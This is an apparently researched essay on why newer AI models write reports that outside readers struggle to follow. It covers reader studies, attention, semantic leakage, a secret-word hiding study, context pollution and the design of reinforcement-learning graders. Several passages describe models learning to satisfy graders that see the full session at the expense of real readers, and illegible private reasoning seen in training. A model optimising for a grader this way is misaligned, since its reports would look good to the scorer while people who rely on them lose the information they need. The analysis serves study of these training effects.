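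The tasks should include long working sessions as well as single questions. In the long sessions, each model version could do the work itself and then report on it. This is realistic, but one report may be clearer only because the work went more smoothly. Alternatively, every version could write a report from the same record of someone else's work. This isolates the writing, but it removes the labels that a model coins while working. A good study would do both, and would also ask a competent person to write a report from the same record, since people suffer from the curse of knowledge too.

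People who have never seen the session should then read the reports and answer questions about them. Formulas can't replace these readers. The widely used Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Fable's sentence "The run day speaks first" is baffling, but it has five words of one syllable each, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 1.95 + 11.8 − 15.59, or about −1.8, well below first-grade level. A cloze test, in which people fill in words deleted from a text, can also miss this kind of confusion, because a reader might correctly restore "fix" in "the cache fix" without knowing what anyone had fixed.

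Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which report should write the questions from the record of the work, so that leaving out the hard parts doesn't improve a report's score. Each reader should see only one report on each task, because the first would help them understand the second. The researchers should also record how long readers take, since a report twice as long may be clearer but take longer to read. They should record how much each reader already uses AI, since regular users may have become familiar with how models write.

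Small studies won't settle whether newer models' writing is harder to follow. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent correct, a study needs about 350 independent answers for each version. Several answers about the same report aren't independent, so a study that collects them would need more than 350, spread over many tasks.

### Why the grader must not see the context

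A grader who has read the record of the work can understand a report that nobody else can. This is the problem with having one grader compare each report with the record, although it would take fewer resources. The following example and all its numbers are invented. A model has spent an afternoon finding out why a theatre's ticket website crashes, and the theatre manager will read one of two reports.

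> **Report A.** The Saturday failure was the double-hold, not the gateway. The hold fix is in and the replay is clean. Nightly still needs the flag, so leave it on until Dana's batch clears.

> **Report B.** The ticket website crashed on Saturdays because it reserved some seats twice. We have corrected this, and the site no longer crashes when we repeat last Saturday's orders. The nightly sales report still depends on the old booking system, so please leave that system on until Dana has finished the refunds.

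The grader has the whole session and checks each report for four facts. In the session, "the flag" means the switch that keeps the old booking system running, and "Dana's batch" means the refunds. The grader finds all four facts in both reports and scores each 4 out of 4. Then 25 people who never saw the session read report A, and 25 others read report B.

| Question | Grader: is the fact in A and B? | Readers of A who answer correctly | Readers of B who answer correctly |
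|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the website crash? | Both | 5 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| How did anyone check the repair? | Both | 3 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| What should the manager leave on? | Both | 2 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Until when? | Both | 9 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Total | 4 of 4 each | 19 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Suppose an older model had written report B and a newer model had written report A. The grader would report no change, even though the readers' score would have fallen from 90 to 19 percent. A grader who also liked brevity would prefer the newer model's report, because it has 32 words and the older model's has 51.

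A third group of readers could show what is wrong with report A. Before reading it, they learn what a hold, the gateway, the replay and the flag are, and what Dana is working on, but not what the model found. If they get 85 of 100 answers right, the sentences are fine and the problem is the missing context. If they get only 40, the sentences themselves are also hard to read. Comparing readers with and without this briefing across model versions would separate a decline in reader modelling from a general increase in density, which the existing studies can't do.

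### Can a model stand in for the reader?

Human readers are slow and expensive, so one alternative is to give the report to a model that hasn't seen the session. A common suggestion is to use a weak model, on the theory that if it understands the report, people will too.

The objection is that a weak model is a poor substitute for an uninformed reader. The theatre manager is intelligent but doesn't know what happened that afternoon. A weak model has read a vast amount about software, so it may recognise "gateway" and "replay" at once but lose track of an argument that the manager would follow easily. It could therefore pass a report full of jargon and fail a clear but demanding one. A strong model without the context would follow the argument, but it would be even better at guessing what the jargon means, especially if it uses the same jargon in its own writing.

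Some evidence supports using weaker models as stand-ins for human readers. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* cites studies in which smaller models predicted people's reading times better than larger ones, and in which limiting a model's memory also improved its predictions. But reading times reflect how hard a sentence is to process, not whether the reader knows which flag the writer means.

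Testers can check a stand-in by giving some of the reports to both it and people, then seeing whether it misses the same questions. They would need to repeat this for each new version of the model that writes the reports, because a stand-in that matches people on Opus 5's reports may understand those of a model more like itself better than people do. The stand-in should also lack the context itself. Asking a model that has seen the session to imagine a reader who hasn't would bring back the problem with the grader, and even GPT-5 often made this kind of mistake in Gu and colleagues' stories.

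### Longer tasks

People now ask models to do much longer jobs, and developers encourage it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends the model for work that would take a person "hours, days, or weeks". Parrott and Shipper say Fable 5.1 can work on coding problems for days at a time.

Complaints could rise just because tasks get longer, even if newer models explain things as well as older ones did. Suppose, for illustration, that every version of a model explains 95 percent of the things its reader hasn't seen. If a report on a short task mentions 10 such things, the chance that it leaves at least one unexplained is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If a report on a long task mentions 60, the chance is about 95 percent.

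This is a strong objection to using complaints as evidence of a decline, but it can't explain all the differences between models. Graphite gave every model equally short articles to write, and the score for mannered prose still rose from Opus 4 to Opus 5. The linguists limited all the chats they collected to 12 turns, and Opus 5 still differed from Opus 5.5. Models therefore differ in how densely they write even when the task stays the same, but it is unknown whether they also differ in how well they allow for what a reader has missed.

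Researchers could find out by testing old and new models on both short and long tasks. If the new models write worse on both, their writing has declined. If old and new models do equally well on short tasks and equally badly on long ones, the cause is the longer tasks. Older models may be unable to finish the long tasks, and comparing only the ones they finish would favour them, since those are probably easier. For these models, researchers would have to supply a record of completed work and ask only for the report.

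## Why does earlier conversation leak into text meant for a new reader?

When a model writes "the result is 10, not 5" for a reader who never saw the 5, the 5 usually comes from the model's context. Each word a model writes can depend on everything in that context, and experiments show that this material can shape a text even when the model is told to leave it out. This helps explain why leaks happen, but it can't explain on its own why newer models would leak more, because older models worked the same way.

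### How attention works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. A transformer represents each token by lists of numbers, and attention uses three of these. The query stands for the kind of information that would be useful at the current position, the key for the kind of information a token carries, and the value for the information itself. The full operation is

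$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of entries in each key. The model multiplies the current query by the key of every visible token, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives each token a score, which is high when the query and key match. Dividing by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>* keeps long lists from producing extreme scores. Softmax then turns the scores *s* into weights *w* that add up to 1:

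$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a model is revising a report and has just written "The result is". Its context contains the correct figure (10), the withdrawn figure (5), and the word "Tuesday". The scores below are invented.

| Token | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Weight | Weight with 100 more tokens |
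|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 54.6 | 86.7% | 33.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 7.4 | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

The withdrawn figure gets 11.7 percent of the weight. Lowering its score to −10 would cut this to less than one part in a million, but no score can cut it to zero, because *e* raised to any power is positive. The last column adds 100 irrelevant tokens with a score of 0. Each gets very little weight, but together they get 61 percent, and the correct figure's share falls to about a third.

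Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved limits on how uneven the weights can be. If δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among *n* tokens, then at the usual setting every weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta}\le w_i\le\frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

They gave a small Google model, Gemma 2B, about 4,000 tokens of computer code and measured the gap in each of its attention heads, the copies of the operation that run side by side. The average gap was 5.69, which gives the top token about 300 times the weight of the bottom one, but no more than about 7 percent of the total. Some heads had gaps as large as 14.78 and could put much more of their weight on a single token.

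Some text does get an attention weight of exactly zero. A model mustn't use later tokens while it learns to predict them, so the software sets their scores to minus infinity. Developers can also restrict attention to nearby tokens to save computation, although information from further back can still arrive through the tokens in between. And a model can't use anything the software has deleted from the context.

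### A visible word need not matter

A token can have a weight above zero without changing what the model writes. Values are long lists of numbers, but this example treats each as a single number measuring how strongly the token pushes the model to mention a correction. If the 5 has a value of 3, it contributes 0.117 × 3, or about 0.35. Training could reduce that value to 0, so that the 5 contributes nothing whatever its weight. Another head could also cancel the contribution by adding −0.35. Even if neither happens, the push may be too weak to change the next word.

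Attention weights are a poor guide to how much earlier text influences a model's answer. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations that had ended in a bad answer, replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model redo the rest. In Qwen3-14B, the one open model they looked inside, the amount of attention to a reply didn't show whether replacing it would improve the final answer.

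A model also has good reasons to keep track of the withdrawn figure. It has to recognise the 5 to replace it throughout the report, and the user may ask why the figure changed. A competent writer uses such material without mentioning it to readers who don't need it.

### Semantic leakage

Irrelevant material often influences what models write. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues named this "semantic leakage" in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) and measured it in 13 models. For instance, a model given "He likes yellow. He works as" may continue with "a school bus driver".

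Words can leak from a sentence about one person into an answer about another, so leakage is probably not just an attempt to keep the description of one person consistent. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave models a fact about one person and asked about another, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They then checked whether the answer was closer in meaning to "koalas" than an answer given without the first sentence. This would happen half the time by chance, but it happened more often in all nine models. Four of them leaked more when the fact was about someone else than when it was about the same person.

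The same happened with gender stereotypes. When "someone" walked past a flower shop or came across something else that people associate with women, the models said the person was likely female 34.8 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent when the person was only walking down the street. Across male and female stereotypes, encountering the thing shifted the answers 73 percent as much as using it did.

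Eight of the nine models were small open ones, and the ninth was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts were only a sentence or two long, so the models had little other information to use. A person might also suspect that the prompt mentioned koalas for a reason. Still, a fact about Henry affected an answer about Michael, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro filled its *Dixit* clues with stories whether or not it knew that anyone else had read them.

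### Keeping a secret word

A tougher test is to tell the model what to keep out. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model a secret word, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", and told it to write a short story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. A second model, normally another copy of the first, then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one written with a given word. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

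Some models tend to pick whichever story comes first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the five main models. For the second column, the model had stricter instructions to avoid any theme, image or wording that someone could associate with the secret.

| Writer | Story, ordered not to reveal the word | Story, ordered to avoid all associations | Five-paragraph essay | Short joke |
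|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 53.3 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

As instructed, the models left the secret word out of every story, but it still influenced the setting and imagery. When the secret word was "violin", Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a woman who tightened its strings and found a bow. A guesser with no list of candidate words and up to 20 guesses per attempt named Opus 4.6's exact secret word in 14 of 30 attempts.

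Opus 4.6 scored 78 percent whether or not it was told not to reveal the word. GPT-5.4's score fell from 99 percent without that instruction to 41.9 percent with it.

The models leaked nothing in short jokes because they kept telling the same ones. For 11 of the 15 secrets, Opus 4.6 told the joke that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. Some models did leak secrets in longer jokes of three or four paragraphs. The essays were nearly as long as the stories, but only Llama 4 leaked secrets in them, apparently through its choice of topic. Holtzman and West suspect that an essay's fixed structure leaves less room for the secret to influence the text. If so, models may leak less in this way in reports than in stories, since the task already determines most of what a report is about.

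The results are less certain than they look because the significance tests treated each model's 420 choices as separate evidence. Those choices came from only 15 stories, each compared with all the others, so one odd story could affect many of them. Opus 4.6's score of 76.4 percent with words it had picked itself is probably too high to be an accident, but its score fell to 62.6 percent with 15 ordinary nouns such as "ice" and "processing".

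### Why a score below chance gives the secret away

A guesser that picks the right one of two stories only 25 percent of the time would be right 75 percent of the time if it reversed every choice. Only a score near 50 percent means that it has learned nothing from the stories.

Scores fall below 50 percent when a model steers away from its secret. Opus 4.6, told to avoid everything associated with "patience", wrote about a man who throws a plate at the kitchen wall and drives off at more than ninety. A guesser who has to find the "patience" story will pick the other one, because almost any other story seems closer to patience.

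Sonnet 4.6 gave away one secret even more clearly by avoiding it. Under the stricter instructions, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those where the secret was "violin" or "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead. Someone who had read several of its stories could work out the secret from the missing lighthouse.

The guesser can use a below-chance score only if it knows that the writer is avoiding something. Telling the guesser to look for conspicuous absences raised its accuracy from 25.0 to 59.5 percent on Opus 4.6's stories, but only from 26.0 to 34.3 percent on Sonnet 4.6's. The stricter orders also worked well against a guesser with no candidate word, which named the secret in 2 of 210 attempts instead of 45.

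GPT-5.4's score of 41.9 percent is harder to interpret. Its guesser was always right about "entropy" and always wrong about "bracket", so a few different stories might have moved the average above 50 percent. The score was also below 50 percent with two other sets of words, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But when DeepSeek read the same stories, it scored exactly 50 percent.

Documents that include traces of their own revisions can have a similar fault. For example, the emphasis on all eight steps running suggests that the sentence replaced a warning.

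### Is attention to blame?

Holtzman and West suggest that attention itself makes it hard for a model to keep a word secret, because the model must attend to the word to avoid it, and this lets the word influence the text. A story involves many choices between nearly equal options, such as whether to set it in an office or an orchestra, and a slight influence from "violin" could decide one of them. They add that models contribute little randomness of their own, so when the prompt is short, little else can affect these choices.

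In another experiment, the researchers told the model to focus on a decoy word instead. With Llama 4, guessers' detection of the real secret fell to 51 percent, while they detected the decoy 71 percent of the time. The shift was partial for DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 and absent for Sonnet 4.6. Across 75 decoy stories, the guesser named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for the same story.

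Holtzman and West take this as evidence that attention drives the leak, but they studied only the finished texts and didn't measure or change attention inside any model. A model that followed the instruction to focus on "copper" would also write about copper. The jokes show that a word can be in the model's context and leave no trace in the output, so attention can't be enough to cause the leak. Attention is clearly necessary in the sense that a model can't leak a word it never received, but that would be true of any design that lets a model use its instructions.

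The results for smaller models also suggest that something besides attention matters. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, whereas one with 70 billion scored 84 percent. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59 percent with 4 billion parameters, which the researchers call marginal, and 83 to 84 percent with 12 and 27 billion. All of these models use attention, but the larger ones may be better at keeping track of their instructions and more varied in what they write, which would give a small influence more word choices to affect.

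*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) tested the related idea that small models lack the associations that leak. According to Holtzman and West, it also found more leakage in larger models. In the secret-word test, though, small models may have appeared to leak less just because they were poor guessers. Models normally guessed the secret words from their own stories, and a better reader can find more of them. Opus 4.6 identified DeepSeek's secrets 86.7 percent of the time, while DeepSeek itself identified 77.6 percent.

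### A model's own earlier replies

In an ordinary conversation, nobody has told the model to keep anything secret, and the model wrote much of the context itself. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context pollution" for errors, fabrications and habits of style that spread from earlier replies to later ones. In one example, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model switched methods but kept a UMAP setting, which introduced a bug.

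They had GPT-5.2 write replies in 150 real conversations and asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to look for such cases. It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3 percent), including at least one in 39.3 percent of the conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 had stuck to the content or approach of an earlier reply even though the user had asked for something else. The earlier replies came from the ChatGPT models people had been using at the time, but GPT-5.2 received them as its own.

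Long contexts cause problems whatever they contain, so Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. They retested 96 cases covering the three most common kinds of pollution, and the pollution disappeared in all of them. This shows that the content of the replies matters, not just their length, but the result overstates the effect. Some faults would presumably have disappeared anyway if GPT-5.2 had tried again, and the model can't carry over a wrong setting from replies that have been removed.

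One of the new replies is a clear example of leaked history. GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". The person who had written the messages never saw any filler and would not have known what the apology was about.

Li and colleagues found a smaller average effect with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. When they replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" in 2,973 simulated conversations and asked for the final answer again, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of conversations, filler of the original length helped just as much as the single word, so here too the benefit didn't come from a shorter context.

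The results varied widely around the average. On pass-or-fail tasks, removing the model's earlier replies turned 50.9 percent of failures into passes but 14.7 percent of passes into failures. It helped most when the model had to choose the right commands for another program, and it hurt when the model was writing code. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier replies. A model that ignored everything it had said before would therefore make different mistakes, which limits the gain from removing history.

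### Values that are out of date

Psychologists call it proactive interference when something a person learned earlier makes it harder to recall something newer. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun tested language models for it with a stream of updates. In a simple version, a model might read a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and be asked for the latest reading. Their main test used 46 categories, such as tools and landforms, and changed the value in each up to 400 times.

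Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of updates doubled. The wrong answers were mostly values that a later update had replaced. Accuracy declined almost as much when the researchers kept the input length fixed and asked about more categories, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Larger models lost less accuracy, but models that accept longer inputs had no such advantage.

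Telling a model to forget the earlier values barely helped, and sometimes shifted its answers towards the value just before that instruction. Models could correctly identify the end as the place to find the answer and still get it wrong. Inserting a made-up exchange that made the earlier updates look like a finished task worked better, but accuracy still fell as updates accumulated. The experiments ended in May 2025, so they include none of the models in the 2026 complaints.

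Interference can explain a report that still gives the old figure. "The result is 10, not 5" is a different mistake, because the model gives the current figure and mentions the old one anyway. A figure in a report also rarely changes hundreds of times, and with only three updates the medium-sized and large models made no mistakes. But an instruction to forget something doesn't remove it from the context, and that applies to reports too.

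### Information that gets lost

Models can also make too little use of what came earlier. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. For example, the user might ask how much profit a friend made on a house, then give the purchase price, then the cost of repairs. Across six kinds of task, 15 models performed an average of 39 percent worse than when they received the complete instruction at once. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept about 95 percent of their performance on the complete instruction, so rewording the instructions as pieces had done little harm.

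This can happen in the same conversation as leakage, even though in leakage irrelevant words have too much influence. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer before they had all the facts, and then relied too heavily on that first answer. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in between. Such a model might write a report that defends a guess the reader never saw and omits a requirement the reader had stated.

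Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss shrank to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In the same kind of test, Li and colleagues found a loss of 0.137 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.193 for GPT-4o. These tasks have checkable answers and no outside reader, but the results show no sign that models in general have become worse at handling a conversation.

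### Can attention explain a decline?

Attention alone can't explain a change, because models have used it since 2017. If newer models leak more of the earlier conversation, something else must have changed, either in the input to attention or in how models use its output.

Model size may be one cause, since larger models leaked more in the secret-word test. But leakage jumped between 8 and 12 billion parameters, a size that the leading models passed years ago, and Gemma 3 leaked no more with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion. Opus 4.6 leaked eight points more than Sonnet 4.6, which is probably smaller, but Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes and the difference could easily come from a few stories.

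Longer contexts may also contribute to the leak. Chroma, which sells a database for AI applications, tested 18 models for its report *Context Rot* (2025) and found that they became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. A long session also leaves more old labels and withdrawn figures in the context. On the other hand, each token's share of the attention weight tends to shrink as more tokens are added, and Holtzman and West expect a longer, richer prompt to hide a secret better. A long context could therefore make any one item less likely to leak while giving the model many more items that could leak.

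The most plausible explanation is private working material, such as files and reasoning that the user has never read. In a 2023 chat, the user had typed or received nearly everything in the context, but a coding agent's context may be mostly private material. The attention formula applies the same way to a private note and a message to the user. Chat software inserts markers that show where each piece of text came from, but a model has to learn in training what they imply about the reader.

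This explanation is untested, and it fits the Claudish that follows long reasoning better than the Claudish in first replies. Researchers could test it by giving several versions of a model the same conversation, with and without a set of private notes, and counting the labels from the notes that appear in each report.

Private material in the prompt also would not explain why models that receive the same prompt behave so differently. An order not to reveal the secret word had a large effect on GPT-5.4 and none on Opus 4.6, although the word was in both models' prompts. That difference probably comes from their training, which developers change with every new version.

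## Have models been trained to write for other AI systems?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so a model's writing comes to suit whoever or whatever scores it. For recent models, the scorer has often been another AI system. In 2026 several people, including an Anthropic engineer, suggested that this causes Claudish. Training could have caused it through graders that see the whole working session, practice at briefing other agents, rewards for short correct answers in mathematics and code, or private reasoning whose style carries over into answers. Each of these would produce somewhat different faults.

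### Anthropic's own explanation

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). The next day Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, explained why the models before it had written badly. According to IT之家, he said that Anthropic had concentrated more on mathematics and code after Opus 4.6, and that it had also trained the later models heavily in writing technical explanations for other AI models. Kernion considers this training in writing for other models the main cause of Claudish.

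In his view, Claude adapted to the psychology of language models. A model has far more working memory than a person and notices finer details, so text that suits a model seems to people like a dense heap of information. He compared this to autistic people who talk only with one another and develop a way of speaking that works well within the group but is hard for outsiders to follow.

Kernion traced the problem to the rewards, some of which favour text that AI models understand and others text that people understand. The more a developer trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward plain, concise explanations to compensate. He said he hadn't been so pleased with a model's writing since Opus 4.6, though the problem remains hard.

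IT之家 published all this in Chinese, so the original English wording is uncertain. The claim that Opus 4.6 was the last Anthropic model to write really well comes from the article's opening question, not a quotation, although Kernion's remark about Opus 5.5 implies something similar.

Kernion's explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, because he knows how Anthropic trained these models and it is awkward for a company to admit a fault in several of its products. But the article gives no measurements to support it, and he was praising a new model the day after its release. Some outside figures fit his dates. The user who counted "load-bearing" found the jump between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and both the linguists and Graphite found Opus 5.5 plainer than Opus 5.

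*AI 写作特征减少* (杨, 2026) describes another comparison, made by Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. In replies from August and September, the average sentence shrank from 12.1 words in Opus 5 to 10.0 in Opus 5.5, while the average reply grew from 453 words to 481, or from about 37 sentences to 48. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to spread its material over more, shorter sentences. It also used 73 percent fewer semicolons. These figures don't measure whether it explains what its reader hasn't seen.

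A model that writes good prose can still leak information from its context. Opus 4.6, which Kernion remembers fondly, was among the models that leaked the most in the secret-word test.

### A grader that has read everything

IT之家's article doesn't mention how much of a session the graders could see. The user who collected phrases such as "3-submission backtest budget" suspects that this matters a great deal. A grader needs the record of the work to check whether a report is true. A model grader can read the entire record, including every file and command, and look up any label the report leaves undefined. After millions of graded attempts, the model being graded might learn to write as if every reader had seen the full record.

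Suppose the score depends on how many questions about the work someone could answer after reading the report, minus a small penalty for each word. If the grader has the whole context, the reward is

$$R_{\text{context}}(y)=q(y,c)-\lambda\,|y|$$

and if the grader knows only what an outside reader knows, it is

$$R_{\text{reader}}(y)=q(y,k)-\lambda\,|y|$$

Here *y* is the report, |*y*| is its length in words, *c* is the context, *k* is what the outside reader already knows, *q* is the share of questions answered correctly, and λ is the penalty per word.

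The two invented reports about the theatre's ticket website show how much difference this makes. Report A, which used undefined labels, had 32 words, and report B had 51. The grader with access to the session found all four facts in both reports. But outside readers answered 19 percent of the questions correctly after reading A and 90 percent after reading B. The table uses a penalty of 0.005 per word.

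| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the grader has the context | 1 − 0.160 = 0.840 | 1 − 0.255 = 0.745 |
| Reward if the grader knows only what the reader knows | 0.19 − 0.160 = 0.030 | 0.90 − 0.255 = 0.645 |

Report A wins by 0.095 when the grader has the context and loses by 0.615 when it doesn't. With the same restraint on training as in the length-penalty experiment (β = 0.04), a lead of 0.095 multiplies the odds of writing report A by

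$$e^{0.095/0.04}\approx 10.8$$

A model that had written each kind of report half the time would end up writing A about 91 percent of the time.

The same calculation applies to a single definition. Adding "which keeps the old booking system running" after "the flag" in report A adds seven words, which lowers the score by 0.035. A grader with the context would not raise its score in return, because it already knew what the flag does. But if the definition raised the number of readers who knew what to leave on from 2 of 25 to 21 of 25, their overall score would rise by 0.19, for a net gain of 0.155.

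Without the penalty for length, the grader with the context would score both reports 1, and training would favor neither. So a grader that sees the session can't by itself explain why a model learns to leave out definitions. It removes the incentive to include them, but something else must lead the model to omit them, such as pressure to be brief or a habit of copying from working notes.

A developer could also mix the two kinds of grading. If a share *p* of the attempts went to graders without the context, report A's lead would be 0.095 − 0.71*p*, which reaches zero when *p* is about 13 percent. Doubling the penalty per word would raise that share to about 27 percent. These figures depend on the invented example, but they fit Kernion's point that stronger pressure in one direction needs stronger pressure in the other to balance it.

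Developers publish little about their graders, so it is unclear how often real graders see the whole session. According to one participant in an online debate about models' reasoning, Anthropic accidentally sent the private reasoning of several recent models to the grader in some training episodes, without instructions on how to use it. In those episodes, the grader had even the text that users are least likely to read. That doesn't show that the grader accepted undefined labels, and a grader that scored unreadable reasoning lower would have pushed the models towards clearer language.

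### Recipients that repair mistakes

Armin Ronacher, a programmer, found a similar problem in how Claude uses tools. To change a file, a coding agent sends a tool a structured request containing the text to replace and the new text. The coding tool Pi accepts only these two fields for each replacement. Ronacher reported in *Better Models* (2026) that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added made-up fields such as "requireUnique", "notes" and "cost", which made Pi reject the request. None of the older Claude models did this. In the failed requests Ronacher inspected, the edit itself was correct.

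Ronacher's best guess is that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code accepts several names for the same field, repairs broken characters and silently drops fields it doesn't recognise. A malformed request would therefore still complete the task and earn the reward, giving the model little reason to write a correct one. Similarly, a grader that already has the context to understand "the flag" would accept a report that doesn't explain it.

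Opus 4.5 had adapted very well to unfamiliar tools, and Ronacher had expected newer models to keep getting better at this. The finding shows that a model can improve at a job while getting worse at communicating with a recipient it didn't train with. Users say something similar about Claude's reports.

But these failures are malformed requests rather than prose, and they were hard to reproduce. Opus 4.8 failed about 20 percent of the time when continuing one particular user's session, but never when given a fresh request to edit a file. Ronacher also makes clear that the proposed cause is a guess, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how it trains its models to use tools.

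Ronacher found no such regression in OpenAI's Codex models, although he couldn't yet test GPT-5.6. But users complain of undefined labels and leaked corrections in GPT-5.5's output, so Anthropic's forgiving coding tool can't be the only cause of badly written reports.

### Briefing other agents

Coding agents now write a good deal of text that only other agents will read. An agent with a large job may assign parts of it to subagents, with a written brief for each. When a session becomes too long for the context, the software has the model summarise it, deletes most of the record and lets the model continue from the summary, a process called compaction. If a developer rewards a model in training for finishing the job, a brief or summary scores well when the next model can continue the work from it.

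That next model has probably had the same training as the writer, so it knows the same technical terms. If a brief mentions "initialVerification", it can search the code for the name in seconds. It can also read a page of dense half-sentences without getting tired. A manager who receives the same page can do none of this, and the manager's difficulty would never affect the training.

But a subagent that has only the brief is also an outside reader. If the brief mentions "the cache fix" and nothing in the files shows which fix that was, the subagent may do the wrong thing, and the whole job may fail. Training on briefs would therefore produce dense text, full of file names and specialist vocabulary, but it should teach a model to explain labels from the session that the recipient can't look up. A grader with the whole context would accept those labels unexplained. So Kernion's explanation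 fits "byte-identical" and "gated on" well, but it fits "The run day speaks first" rather badly.

Training on handovers could explain leaked history, however. A model that takes over a half-finished analysis benefits from reading "the result is 10, not 5", because otherwise it might find the old calculation in a file and restore the 5. A table of changes since the last version helps it for the same reason. Both are clutter in a report for someone new to the work. If a model learned to write both handovers and reports but got much more practice at handovers, it might well include such remarks in its reports too.

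This last idea is speculative but would be easy to test. A researcher could ask a model to describe the same session in a handover note to another agent and in a report for a new manager, then count the withdrawn figures in each. If both contained about as many, the model would be treating the manager like the agent. If only the handover note contained them, the model could tell the two readers apart, and withdrawn figures in ordinary reports would need a different explanation.

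### Correct answers in few words

When a program scores a model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem, the clarity of any accompanying explanation doesn't affect the score. If there is also a penalty for each token, the model gains by shortening the explanation. The linguists' length-penalty experiment showed that even a very small penalty can change a model's grammar.

Training on mathematics and code doesn't easily explain worse prose by itself, because Opus 5.5 is better at code than Opus 5 and also writes more plainly. Anthropic asked both models to cut the loading times of every page in a web application. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements that also changed how the application behaved. An outside tester used Opus 5.5 to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day. More skill at code evidently doesn't have to make prose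 worse, and Kernion would agree, since he blames the balance of rewards rather than mathematics and code themselves.

Users complain about length as well as compression, which is another difficulty because pressure to be brief should have made the reports short. The user who collected the undefined phrases also finds models "overly verbose" and often has to impose a character limit.

The two complaints are compatible if graders also reward coverage. In the reward formula, each extra fact that a grader looks for raises *q*, and each extra word lowers the reward by λ. A model therefore earns the most reward by including as many facts as possible in very few words each, which produces a long report made of short, dense phrases. Such a report would poorly serve a person who wanted the three most important points, even if every fact in it were true and relevant.

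### Reasoning that nobody else reads

Models write private reasoning before they answer, and the answer usually determines the score. The reasoning doesn't need to make sense to anyone else. Some users think its style spills over into reports, and one passage in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows what that style can become. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.)

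Anthropic used an automated system to sample several hundred thousand transcripts from the models' training. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated how surprising or worrying each was, and researchers read some of the summaries and transcripts. According to a passage quoted in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, the most notable finding was illegible reasoning during long attempts in a few training environments. The model began using invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis.

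The example seems to come from a card game like solitaire. It is one long chain of cards, arrows and abbreviations joined by hyphens, with skulls where a plan fails, the German curse "verdammt" and a long scream in capitals. Parts are still readable. For example, "K♣→t2" presumably moves the king of clubs to the second column. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* leans towards calling this compression rather than a new language, which seems right, at least for the readable parts.

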